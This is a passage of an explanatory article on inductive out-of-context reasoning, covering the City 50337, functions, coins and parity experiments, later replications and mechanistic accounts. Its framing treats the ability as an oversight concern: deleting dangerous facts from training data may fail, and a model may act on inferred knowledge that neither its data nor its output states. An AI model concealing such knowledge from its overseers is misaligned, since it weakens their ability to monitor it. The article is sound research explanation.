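# How language models come to state facts their training data only implied, and what this means for oversight

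## What does it mean for a model to state something it was never shown?

Inductive out-of-context reasoning (inductive OOCR) is a language model's ability to infer a fact from many training documents, none of which contains it, and later use or state that fact. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *Connecting the Dots*. They trained a model on thousands of short documents that gave distances between a place labelled "City 50337" and various known cities. None of the documents contained the city's real name. When the researchers later asked what City 50337 was, with no distances in the prompt and no chance for the model to reason in writing, it often answered Paris.

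The experiment is a proxy for a practical worry. A developer might try to keep a model from learning a dangerous fact by deleting every document that states it. If the model can still infer the fact by combining the remaining documents, the deletion achieves less than the developer thinks.

The model had slightly more than distances to work from. Other documents gave compass directions (City 50337 is north of Kinshasa), and every document opened with a note that a GPS company encodes real cities under ID numbers. The training data therefore stated that the label stood for a city, and the model had to infer only which one.

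### Training, weights and prompts

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, are a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a document, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next piece more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same process of correcting mistakes for deep learning in general. A document remains in the model only as its effect on the weights, which nobody can read the way they would read text.

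Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model trains on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Fine-tuning is later, shorter training on a chosen dataset. A prompt is the text a user gives to the finished model, and it does not change the model's weights. In the city experiment, pretraining had supplied world geography, fine-tuning supplied the distances, and the prompt contained only a question.

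Many models now write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that a person can read, before they answer. Treutlein and colleagues did not allow one, so the model connected the distances with Paris without writing out any steps for a person to read.

Research on this subject often uses low-rank adapters (LoRA). *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced them as a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources, by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. On GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. Adapters also help researchers study what fine-tuning changed, because all the changes are in the added weights.

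As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. A steering vector, which is simpler still, is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations to shift the model's behaviour towards some concept, such as caution. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used both tools when they reran the city task on Gemma 3 12B, a model small enough for researchers to examine its internals.

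### The definition

Treutlein and colleagues define a test of inductive OOCR using a latent variable *z*, a quantity or fact that shapes the training data but is never stated in it. One function, φₜ, generates the training documents d₁, …, dₙ from *z*, and another, φₑ, generates the test questions from *z*. The questions must differ in form from the documents, and answering them well must require having learned *z* from those documents. The prompt at test time may not include any training documents. The questions also draw on skills and knowledge from pretraining, such as knowledge of French cooking, that the fine-tuning data don't contain.

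In the city example, *z* is the real city behind the label. The function φₜ picks a known city at least 2,000 km away and computes the distance. It adds a random error of up to 200 km either way, converts about half the results to miles, rounds to the nearest hundred and puts the figure into one of several phrasings. One resulting document gives the distance between Santiago and City 50337 as 11,800 kilometres. The function φₑ uses the label in questions about which country the city is in, what people commonly eat there and what the city is called.

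An example on a flat map shows why no single document contains the answer. Three known towns are at C = (0,0), A = (6,0) and B = (0,8), and the unknown place is 5 units from each.

- The distance from C leaves every point on a circle: x² + y² = 25.
- The distance from A adds (x − 6)² + y² = 25. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 12x = 36, so x = 3 and y is either 4 or −4. Two candidates remain, (3,4) and (3,−4).
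- The distance from B settles it. The point (3,4) is 5 units from B, while (3,−4) is more than 12 units away.

(A and B would have been enough by themselves here, because they lie exactly 10 units apart and their circles touch at a single point. That is an accident of the round numbers.)

Even then, (3,4) is only a pair of coordinates. To name the place, a language model must also know what is there, which it has to have learned in pretraining. The distances in the real data can also be off by up to 200 km either way, so each circle in the drawing becomes a ring about 400 km wide. A ring that wide can contain both London and Paris, and it takes many rings to tell them apart. The algebra describes what the documents jointly imply, but it doesn't show that the model solves equations.

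In other tasks, a single document doesn't rule out any value of *z*. Treutlein and colleagues also trained models on individual flips of a biased coin, where *z* is the probability of heads. One head is only 8/7 times as likely from a coin with a bias of 0.8 as from one with a bias of 0.7, so distinguishing the two takes flips from many documents.

### Predicting, using and stating

A model can do three things with a latent variable, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. In another task from *Connecting the Dots*, for example, researchers fine-tuned a model on input-output pairs of a function with a meaningless name, such as one that divides by 3 and rounds down, so that 19 gives 6.

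*Predicting* means producing more data of the same kind, such as outputting 13 when given 40. *Using* means applying the function in a task the training data did not contain, such as working backwards from an output to a possible input. *Stating*, or verbalisation, means giving the latent variable itself in words or code when asked, here by writing the definition "x // 3". Treutlein and colleagues call questions that test stating "reflection" evaluations, and they never trained a model on any.

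Correct predictions are the weakest evidence that a model has found the latent variable. In the city task, each unknown place came with distances to 500 known cities. A model asked how far City 50337 is from a new city near Sydney could do fairly well by giving roughly the distance it had learned for Sydney, without linking City 50337 to Paris. Questions about food are harder to answer this way because the model needs the country to choose the dish. But a model can pick the right dish without stating where City 50337 is. This is awkward for an overseer because the model has knowledge and acts on it, but that knowledge is not stated in the training data or the output.

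A model that states the right answer may have guessed it. Because Paris is famous, a model that hasn't learned which city City 50337 is might well say "Paris". Treutlein and colleagues therefore measured how often the model gave the same answer when they asked about the other labels. The answer counts as evidence only to the extent that the model gives it more often for the correct label. The functions need the same check, since a model that named one of the experiment's 19 functions at random would be right one time in 19. The definition depends heavily on such comparisons, because "only by having learned *z*" is a claim about the test that researchers have to defend for each question.

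### What inductive OOCR is not

A language model can produce the same output in different ways. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with Pangolin, a fictitious chatbot from a fictitious company, Latent AI, that answers every question in German. Suppose a model is asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather, and it replies in German. The prompt may have told it to use German, or it may have memorised a training example that matched the prompt word for word. It may also have learned from one document that Latent AI makes Pangolin and from another that Pangolin answers in German, and combined the two facts.

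Only the last of these is out-of-context reasoning, and it isn't the inductive kind because it combines two stated facts. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" at once has presumably combined her birth year, 1989, with the list of laureates. Each premise is a sentence that someone searching the training data could find, and removing either one would break the inference. The training data in the city experiment contains no such sentence, and removing any one distance would change almost nothing.

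Some cases are mixed, with the key facts stated in training and the observations given in the prompt. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained models on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then put examples of one chatbot's behaviour into the prompt. The model had to say which chatbot it was, an inference from observations to the best explanation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, managed this for Pangolin, which replies in German, but struggled with the other two. In inductive OOCR, by contrast, the observations are in the training data and the key fact isn't stated anywhere.

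In-context learning is the other closely related case. The model learns from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights, so an overseer can read the same evidence the model has. Treutlein and colleagues also tested this, placing up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt, again without a chain of thought. On the city questions, GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model they used most, did no better than its baseline.

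The researchers conclude from this failure that the model probably infers the city during fine-tuning, rather than storing the distances and working out the city when asked. A model that can't work out the city from 200 distances in its prompt is unlikely to do so from distances it has to recall. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because fine-tuning used about 5,000 documents for each place, compared with 200 in the prompt, and the researchers made no special effort to optimize the prompts. However, they saw little or no improvement between 10 and 200 examples, which is evidence against the small number of examples being the explanation. GPT-4o did better in context than GPT-3.5, though still worse than fine-tuned models.

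### Where the term comes from

The phrase "out-of-context" entered the field with a 2023 workshop paper by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and others, *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*. In a longer version that October, *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023), the group replaced the names of famous people with random strings. They fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about the strings and, in separate documents, on definitions that linked a string to a person. The definitions improved the model's answers to new questions, even though no definition ever appeared alongside a question. The group chose the name to reflect this separation and to prevent confusion with in-context learning.

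They mainly studied how far models trust different sources, but one of their comparisons comes close to inductive OOCR. For some strings, the model saw no definition, only several questions and answers. It still answered new questions about those strings better than questions about strings it had never seen.

Berglund and colleagues borrowed the phrase in September 2023 and gave the first definition of out-of-context reasoning. They say a model reasons out of context when a training document influences its output even though the document's connection to the prompt is not obvious and takes a sophisticated understanding of both to see. They add that nearly everything a language model does fits this definition to some degree. In a talk that December, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Owain Evans, a co-author of both that paper and *Connecting the Dots*, described it as the ability to produce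 conclusions with a logical form without a chain of thought. In 2024, *Connecting the Dots* added the word "inductive" to distinguish inference from many observations.

Researchers have since used the term in different ways. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, apply it to deductions from relations seen only in training. For example, the model learns that a < b and that b < c, and is then tested on whether a < c. Evans's primer of March 2026 has the broadest definition, covering any conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning appears in neither the prompt nor the written output. This includes mental arithmetic, which need not depend on any particular training document. Evans writes that the reasoning may take place during training or in the forward pass, the single run of computation that produces the next piece of text.

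The primer also cautions that often nobody knows for certain whether a model has reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it, so the best researchers can do is choose examples that it is very unlikely to have memorised. City 50337 is a good example by that standard. The number was random and changed from one training run to the next, so the sentence "City 50337 is Paris" cannot have appeared in the model's pretraining data. That data may well have included true distances between Paris and other cities, though, and a model that had stored enough of them could recognise the pattern. Treutlein and colleagues added the random errors to rule out exact matches of this kind. Approximate matches remain possible, and whether recognising Paris by its distances counts as reasoning depends partly on how the word is defined.

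## What have models been able to state after training on scattered evidence?

City 50337 comes from one of the five tasks in *Connecting the Dots*. In the other four, the latent variable is a set of arithmetic functions, the bias of some coins, an unnamed pair of functions, or a list of hidden ones and zeros. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues ran all five tasks through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains a customer's copy of a model without revealing its weights or the exact training procedure.

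| Task | Latent variable | Documents per model | Models fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The city behind each of 5 labels | 25,225 | 10 GPT-3.5, 5 GPT-4 |
| Functions | The function behind each of 19 names | 96,000 | 10 GPT-3.5 |
| Coins | The bias of each of 4 coins | 6,000 | 24 GPT-3.5, 8 GPT-4 |
| Mixture of Functions | Which 2 of 5 functions produce the data | 6,000 | 20 GPT-3.5, 10 GPT-4 |
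| Parity Learning | The value, 0 or 1, of each of 8 variables | 32,000 | 10 GPT-3.5, 5 GPT-4 |

Few researchers have rerun these five tasks. Evans lists four papers under "connecting the dots" in the March 2026 primer. Apart from the original, only the paper by Wang and colleagues repeats any of the tasks, and it covers just Locations and Functions. Most of the later evidence comes from related tasks.

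### The baseline

The usual baseline in *Connecting the Dots* is how often a model gives the same answer about other names. Suppose a model answers "x + 14" in 60% of its replies about the name given to that function and in 5% of its replies about other names. The model gives that answer about 5% of the time even when it is wrong, so the 55-point difference is evidence that it has associated the function with its name.

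A model that has learned which 19 functions are in the data, but not which name refers to which function, would score no better than this baseline. However, a model can beat the baseline with only partial knowledge of what a label stands for. A model that has worked out only that City 50337 is somewhere in France will probably answer "Paris", and will do so more often for City 50337 than for the label that stands for Tokyo.

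An alternative is to ask the model the same questions before fine-tuning. Treutlein and colleagues do this for the multiple-choice questions in Locations. For open questions, this baseline is too easy to beat, because a model that hasn't been fine-tuned usually refuses to say what City 50337 is.

### Locations

Each model learned about five hidden places at once: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. For each place, 5,000 documents gave the distance and direction to 500 known cities, with each fact phrased five ways. Another 45 documents compared the hidden places with each other. The known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden place, so that a model couldn't borrow the location of a close neighbour.

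When Treutlein and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to name the hidden city without giving it options, it answered correctly 56% of the time. Its estimates of the distance to new faraway cities were off by 283 km on average. Its estimates were worse for cities within 2,000 km of the hidden city, probably because it had rarely had to produce such short distances in training. So a model could do well at naming the city but badly at estimating its distance from a nearby town.

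The multiple-choice questions had five options. If the wrong options were the countries nearest to France, a model could guess France because it lies in the middle of the group, so the researchers used countries around Belgium instead: France, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Germany and the United Kingdom. On a question about common foods, with wrong options drawn from a similar list of countries, GPT-3.5 gave the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing. The researchers had kept only foods whose country GPT-3.5 could already identify, so the question tested knowledge of the place more than knowledge of food.

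The 56% depends on the choice of cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after the researchers supplied distances to nearby Turkish cities. Fine-tuned models could distinguish London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Treutlein and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias from pretraining towards well-known cities, so they chose five famous ones. The distances seem to have narrowed the answer to a region, and the bias towards famous cities largely determined which city in that region the model named. The result would presumably be much worse for a hidden place that few documents mention.

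Success on this task has also been fragile in a newer model, Gemma 3 12B. When Wang and colleagues put adapters on all of its layers, the model showed almost no ability to identify the hidden city. An adapter on a single layer did better, but for Tokyo it reached what they call non-trivial accuracy only when it was on layer 14, 15 or 16. They suspect that training every layer lets the model overfit, fitting the training questions too closely to answer different ones.

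Training on distances failed more clearly in an experiment without natural language. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small models from scratch on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities. The models saw statements such as the distance between two numbered cities, but never coordinates. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the models on one kind of question about them. Models fine-tuned on angles could use the new cities in all seven tasks, while those fine-tuned on distances could only answer distance questions about them. Adding distance questions to other fine-tuning data made the results worse than using the other data alone.

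This is consistent with the Paris result. GPT-3.5 already had much information about Paris and only needed to connect a label to it, whereas Park's models had to fit places they had never encountered into what they had learned about the world. When Park included the invented cities in pretraining, the models placed them as accurately as any others, so their mid-ocean location was not the problem.

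Chance also affects how well a model generalises. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models in nearly the same setting, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They fine-tuned each model on a new angle question, using cities from the same part of the world, then tested it on questions that mixed the Americas with everywhere else. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had finished pretraining with almost equal prediction error. The median model got 89% on questions of the kind it had trained on, so good performance on those didn't show which models would generalise.

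### Functions

Each of the 19 functions had a random six-letter name, and a typical document was a short Python program that printed the function's output for one whole number between −99 and 98. The functions included x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x/3 rounded down, the remainder after dividing x by 2, a test for whether x is even, and two slightly more complex functions, 3x + 2 and −5x + 3. A model's training data included each function with each input about 13 times.

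The hardest question required the model to define a function in code. Treutlein and colleagues ran the model's code and accepted it if it gave the right outputs, so an unusual but equivalent definition counted. GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with the two more complex ones. It also did better than the baseline at choosing a function's English description, picking the name that matched a given definition, and identifying whether a function's outputs were whole numbers, decimals or true/false values.

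GPT-3.5 could also invert functions, giving an input that would produce a stated output. This is slightly surprising, because earlier work had found that models trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model identifies a simple function and then uses what it learned in pretraining about inverting functions.

Combining two functions was much harder. For this test alone, the researchers trained the models on examples of the test question using eight of the functions, then tested them on the other eleven (leaving out those with true/false outputs). The models beat the baseline by 6% when applying one function to the output of another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting two outputs. The researchers call this ability weak but statistically significant.

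Results varied widely between functions. GPT-3.5 defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. It often wrote x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so it had apparently found that the function adds a small number but could not state which. Treutlein and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they mention noise, the influence of other functions in the same run, and the functions' random names as possible causes. For example, a name beginning with "py" sometimes led the model to print the kind of text Python uses to describe a function stored in memory.

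Wang and colleagues repeated the task on Gemma 3 12B with 3x + 2, one of the functions that GPT-3.5 found difficult. As with Locations, adapters on every layer gave a negligible result, but a single adapter in an early or middle layer worked well, with the best result in layer 2. Their scoring checked only whether the model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) was correct, so the figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-3.5's success at writing whole definitions. Still, the experiment replicates the finding on a different company's model and shows that the outcome can depend on where in the network training takes place.

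Pretraining data contains many examples of code and homework that add 14 or divide by 3 and show the results, so a model might match its training pairs to a pattern it has already seen. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on 20 functions that add or subtract a random constant of up to 1,000, and widened the input range to between −1,999 and 1,998. The models could still write definitions for functions such as x + 883, and could invert them.

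This is a good reply to the narrow version of the objection. Pretraining can hardly have included many worked examples of x + 883, so the model must have learned the 883 from the fine-tuning data. The experiment is much weaker evidence that a model can discover an unfamiliar *kind* of function, because every function in it was an addition or a subtraction, and both are very common in pretraining data.

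The experiment also requires less combining of evidence than the city task. Once a model has learned that all the functions in the run add or subtract something, one document in which 100 becomes 983 is enough to give the constant, so the model needs the scattered evidence mainly to learn the shared form. The function x + 883 was also among those used in the extra training on sums and combinations, so the model saw it in more varied settings than a plain list of inputs and outputs. The researchers did not run the in-context comparison for these functions, to save money.

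### Coins

In the Coins task, each document reported the result of a single flip, either directly as H or T or indirectly, such as by saying whether a bet on heads had succeeded. Two of the four coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. Both biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time for half of the models and 80% of the time for the other half.

A short calculation gives the number of flips needed to tell these two cases apart. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.7 or 0.8, with equal chances beforehand, and that n independent flips give H heads. The evidence favours 0.8 when

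(0.8/0.7)^H × (0.2/0.3)^(n − H) > 1,

which happens when H is more than about 75.2% of n. For 122 flips, the cut-off is therefore 92 heads.

- A 0.7 coin gives 85.4 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.1. It reaches 92 or more about 11% of the time, and the observer then wrongly chooses 0.8.
- A 0.8 coin gives 97.6 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. It falls below 92 about 9% of the time, and the observer then wrongly chooses 0.7.

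The average error is just under 10%. Treutlein and colleagues calculated numerically that it takes at least 122 flips to bring the error below 10%, and at least 200 to bring it below 5%. The cut-off is the best one possible, so no other way of interpreting the flips can do better. The models had plenty of evidence, since they trained four times on 1,500 documents for each coin.

When the researchers asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, even those trained on flips of a 0.7 coin, but the models trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly. The researchers could sort 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models into the correct group by the size of this preference. This shows that the models had combined evidence from many flips. But the sorting relies on comparing models with each other, and a user who had only a 0.7 model and asked it directly would probably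 have received the wrong answer.

The models had learned an exaggerated bias. On the training questions, every model gave heads a probability of over 90% for a coin that should have landed heads 80% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that earlier training on human feedback may have pushed the probabilities towards extremes, or that OpenAI's service does something they could not see. They then rescored the answers against the learned biases, in case the models were accurately reporting a wrong value. On the task of writing the coin's probability into code, GPT-4's score rose and GPT-3.5's fell, so the rescoring did not settle whether they were.

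To answer other questions, a model needed to know only the direction of a coin's bias. One asked whether to bet 25 or 75 on heads, and another asked which of the four coins to use if you want heads. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on questions like these but could not tell biased coins from fair ones, while GPT-4 did well at both.

Conversely, *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that language models can describe a target probability correctly and still produce heavily skewed results when asked to flip the coin. Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used a newer task with numerical latent variables that are more complex than a coin's bias. They fine-tuned models to make choices, such as which of two flats to buy, according to hidden weights on each attribute, and then asked the models to report the weights.

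### Mixture of Functions

A label such as "City 50337" gives a model something to attach its conclusions to and indicates that there is something to find out. The Mixture of Functions task has no such label. The researchers assigned each model two of five functions (x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x/2 rounded down, and the remainder after dividing by 2). Each document opened with an instruction such as "Map the input to the output" and then gave three input-output pairs, all from one of the two functions. In one document, 76 became 75, 45 became 44 and −19 became −20.

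Anyone who reads that document can see that the function is x − 1, but no single document shows that the data come from exactly two functions, or what the other function is. A model has to infer those facts across documents.

Treutlein and colleagues tested the model by showing it a training prompt with the outputs blanked out and asking it to select, from a list of five functions, all those that could have been used. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the two correct functions. There are ten possible pairs, so a model that picked a pair at random would be right 10% of the time.

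GPT-3.5 did better than the baseline but still poorly in absolute terms, even though it had learned to predict the training data almost perfectly. It could also say, more often than an untrained model, that there were two functions, and it could give the largest or smallest possible output for an input. These results make it unlikely that inductive OOCR depends entirely on names. However, the blanked-out prompt gave the models some of the same help that a name would, because it indicated which training data the question was about. The researchers acknowledge that the task still relies on associating information with a particular prompt format.

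### Parity Learning

In the last task, eight variables had random names and hidden values, four of them 0 and four of them 1. Each document stated whether the sum of four, five or six variables, sometimes with repeats, was even or odd. The model had to work out the individual values.

Two documents can together determine a value that neither determines alone. If A + B + C + D is odd and A + B + C + D + E is even, then E must be 1, although none of the other four values is known yet. The problem is hard because having only some of the values helps so little with predicting the sums. A model that has the correct values of A, B, C and D but not E can only guess whether the second sum is odd or even. Also, changing every hidden 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0 would leave all the sums of four or six terms odd or even as before, so only the five-term sums can distinguish the true values from their exact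 opposites.

GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of about 80% to the correct value of a variable, compared with 50% for guessing. The score was similar whether the question was in English or in code. The code version resembles the training task, since printing one variable is like printing a sum with a single term, so the English question is better evidence. So are the tests in which the model had to use the value for something else, such as dividing it by 3 or choosing which of two words a program would print. For some of these tests, Treutlein and colleagues first put worked examples with other variables into the prompt, because fine-tuning had made the models tend to answer everything with 0 or 1. The examples showed the form of the answer but contained no information about the hidden values.

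The original researchers repeated only this task on models with public weights. They fine-tuned two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, using adapters and twelve times as many training examples as for GPT-3.5. Both sizes beat the baseline. The 8-billion-parameter model was better at stating the values, and the 70-billion-parameter model was better at some of the tests that used them. The result therefore does not depend on an undisclosed feature of OpenAI's service.

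### The same evidence in a prompt

Treutlein and colleagues compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on all five tasks. On average, GPT-3.5 did worse with the documents in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. In-context, it essentially failed at Coins and Parity Learning, as it had at Locations. It beat the baseline on Functions and Mixture of Functions, and it did better than the fine-tuned models at applying one function to the output of another. On Mixture of Functions, adding more examples made its answers worse.

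For two of the tasks, 200 documents in the prompt should have been enough, even though fine-tuning used up to 32,000. An ideal observer could use 200 flips to tell a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 about 95% of the time. In Parity Learning, eight independent sums determine all eight values, and 200 random documents will almost certainly include them. Yet GPT-3.5 could not even predict whether new sums were odd or even.

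In-context learning may have done poorly largely because GPT-3.5 had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Solving a set of parity sums requires cancelling terms between equations, which a person would do on paper. The researchers leave in-context learning with a chain of thought to future work. They also say that they chose the tasks to demonstrate inductive OOCR, which makes the poor results of in-context learning less surprising. The comparison shows how GPT-3.5 does when it answers immediately, and is only weak evidence about which way of learning is better in general. Park, citing work from 2025, writes that fine-tuning consistently does worse than in-context learning when a model has to integrate new knowledge.

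Later work also suggests that GPT-3.5's failure with coins was not a general one. Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that language models start with a bias towards heads, and that some largely ignore a prompt that only says the coin is unfair. But given enough example flips in the prompt, the models revise their estimate of the bias roughly according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The study tested whether a model gives the right probabilities for the next flip, which is easier than answering the questions about bets and biases that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

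## How does training turn scattered evidence into something a model can say?

Each training step uses only a few documents, and the evidence in them fits many answers. An explanation of inductive OOCR therefore has to show how thousands of these steps can settle on one value, and why the model can put that value into words when it was never trained to do so. Researchers understand fairly well how evidence accumulates in very small models, but less well how a large model turns the result into a sentence.

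### How separate updates add up

The flat map used earlier to define inductive OOCR shows the principle. The known towns are C = (0,0), A = (6,0) and B = (0,8), and the unknown place is 5 units from each of them, at (3,4). Suppose a program stores a guess (x, y) for the unknown place, starting at (4,3). It scores the guess with a loss, here half the sum of the squared distance errors:

L = ½ [(d_C − 5)² + (d_A − 5)² + (d_B − 5)²]

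where d_C, d_A and d_B are the distances from the guess to the three towns. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent moves the guess a small step the opposite way. Each town contributes its distance error multiplied by an arrow of length 1 that points from the town to the guess.

- The guess is exactly 5 units from C, so C contributes nothing.
- The guess is 3.61 units from A, which is 1.39 too close. A contributes (0.77, −1.16).
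- The guess is 6.40 units from B, which is 1.40 too far. B contributes (0.88, −1.10).

The gradient is the sum, about (1.65, −2.26). With a step size of 0.3, the guess moves to about (3.5, 3.7), and the loss falls from 1.96 to 0.32. A second step moves the guess to about (3.3, 3.9).

Training on C's distance alone would never have moved the guess from (4,3), because that point is already the correct distance from C. The three distances together locate the place because training on each one adjusts the same two numbers. The program could process them one at a time, since each small step starts where the last one ended. Random errors in the data, like the 200 km errors in the city experiment, push the guess in different directions and largely cancel out over thousands of documents.

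This example only illustrates the principle. Nobody has found a pair of numbers inside GPT-3.5 that holds the coordinates of City 50337. The program also had to represent the city as a single point, because that point's coordinates were its only adjustable numbers. A language model has billions of weights and could instead store the distances as a table, with one entry for each known town. The table would fit the training data perfectly without locating the city. The example therefore doesn't explain why training would produce something like a shared point rather than a table.

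### Why a model doesn't just store a table

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice in small models trained from scratch. The training data described a graph with many separate paths leading out from one central node. The models learned which nodes are neighbours and, for 75% of the paths, learned to name the first node when given the last. The researchers then tested them on the remaining paths.

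On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the models named the right first node with up to 100% accuracy. A model with only a table of neighbours would have to trace the path back one node at a time, for up to ten steps, without writing anything down, and learning to do that from the final answer alone should be extremely hard. But nodes on the same path had similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each node, so the model could pick the first node whose embedding was most like the last node's. The same clustering appeared in models trained only on pairs of neighbours, with no questions about paths.

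No single pair of neighbours shows which nodes share a path, so working this out is much like inferring a city from distances. Because the model had no pretraining, it can't have known about the paths beforehand.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested and rejected several obvious explanations for the clustering. The models had room for a table, and they learned one when the researchers froze the embeddings. On very small graphs, a table was also faster to learn, forming in about two training steps, compared with about 100 for the clustered arrangement. In a simplified two-layer model, the researchers trace the clustering to a spectral bias, a tendency of training to represent each node mainly by the broadest patterns in the graph. It is not yet known whether the same explanation holds for full-size language models.

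Sometimes training does produce something closer to a table. When Park fine-tuned small models on distances to invented cities, the models could use those cities only in distance questions. Park also examined the models with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads a quantity, here a city's coordinates, from a model's activations. A probe fitted to real cities located the invented ones fairly well when the fine-tuning data contained no distance questions, but its errors were nearly ten times as large when the data did contain them. Park hypothesizes that distance training stored the new cities in directions that the other tasks don't use. The finding is a correlation, and Park does not identify what makes distances different, but it shows that a model can have a good map shared across tasks and still fail to add a new city to it.

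### Factorised weights and false associations

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact account of why training can fill in something missing from the data. In its task, every person lives in a city and speaks a language, and everyone in the same city speaks the same language. The training data gives every person's city but only some people's languages. No document states the rule that links a city to its language, so the model has to infer it from the people whose city and language are both given.

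The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with a single attention head. An attention head moves information from earlier words to the position where the model makes its prediction. It uses a value matrix, W_V, to extract the information and an output matrix, W_O, to convert it into scores for possible answers. Because one matrix directly follows the other, theorists often multiply them in advance and train the resulting matrix. This doesn't change what the model can compute.

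Keeping two of the model's matrices separate, rather than merging them into one, changes what the model learns. Huang and colleagues used 80 people and 20 city-language pairs, with four people for each pair. The training data gave the language of just one person in each group of four. Both versions of the model learned the training data perfectly, but only the factorised version, with separate matrices, generalised to give the right language for the other 60 people.

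The difference arises because many solutions fit the data, and gradient descent tends towards a different one in each case. With merged weights, it tends towards the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With factorised weights, it tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly the matrix uses one of the separate patterns that make it up, so a matrix whose rows all repeat one pattern has a small nuclear norm for its size.

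A simplified example with two people shows the effect. Alice and Bob both live in Paris, and the training data states that Alice speaks French but gives no language for Bob. Let the rows of a matrix be Alice and Bob, and the columns "Paris" and "French". The training data sets three entries to 1 and leaves Bob's score for French, x, open:

| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | x |

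- The squared Frobenius norm is 3 + x². It is smallest at x = 0, so Bob gets no score for French.
- The squared nuclear norm of a two-by-two matrix is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant, here 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|. It is smallest at x = 1, where the nuclear norm is 2. At x = 0 it is √5, or about 2.24.

Minimising the nuclear norm therefore gives Bob the same score for French as Alice, because the two rows then repeat one pattern.

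In the full analysis, the training data requires only that the right answer's score exceed every wrong answer's by at least 1, without fixing individual entries. Huang and colleagues prove that, for people whose language is missing from training, factorised weights give the right answer a lead of at least √(m_train/m_test), capped at 1. Here m_train is the number of people per city whose language is in the training data, and m_test is the number whose language isn't. In the experiment these are one and three, so the lead is at least about 0.58. With merged weights, the right language has no lead over the others. Any positive lead is enough for a correct answer, so one example per city can be enough with factorised weights.

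The proof covers only a single layer with a fixed attention pattern. But ordinary language models also keep the two matrices separate, so the same preference could operate in them.

The calculation doesn't depend on what the columns mean. If the second column were "writes code in Java", minimizing the nuclear norm would mark Bob as a Java programmer because Alice is one and they live in the same city. Huang and colleagues tested for such false associations by fine-tuning five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on fictitious people. One dataset paired cities with their actual languages. The other four used pairs with no real connection, such as a country with a programming language, a sport with a type of music, or a city with the wrong language.

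The researchers ranked ten possible answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the best rank. For true pairs, the right answer had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13. Results for false pairs varied much more. For cities paired with wrong languages, Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.19 and Qwen-2-7B averaged 4.55. A model that had learned only which five answers were of the right type, and guessed among them, would average 2. The models beat that average in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and false pairing, but sometimes only slightly. Large models do seem to have a bias towards shared patterns, and what a model has already learned makes some patterns much easier to learn than others.

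### What pretraining has to supply

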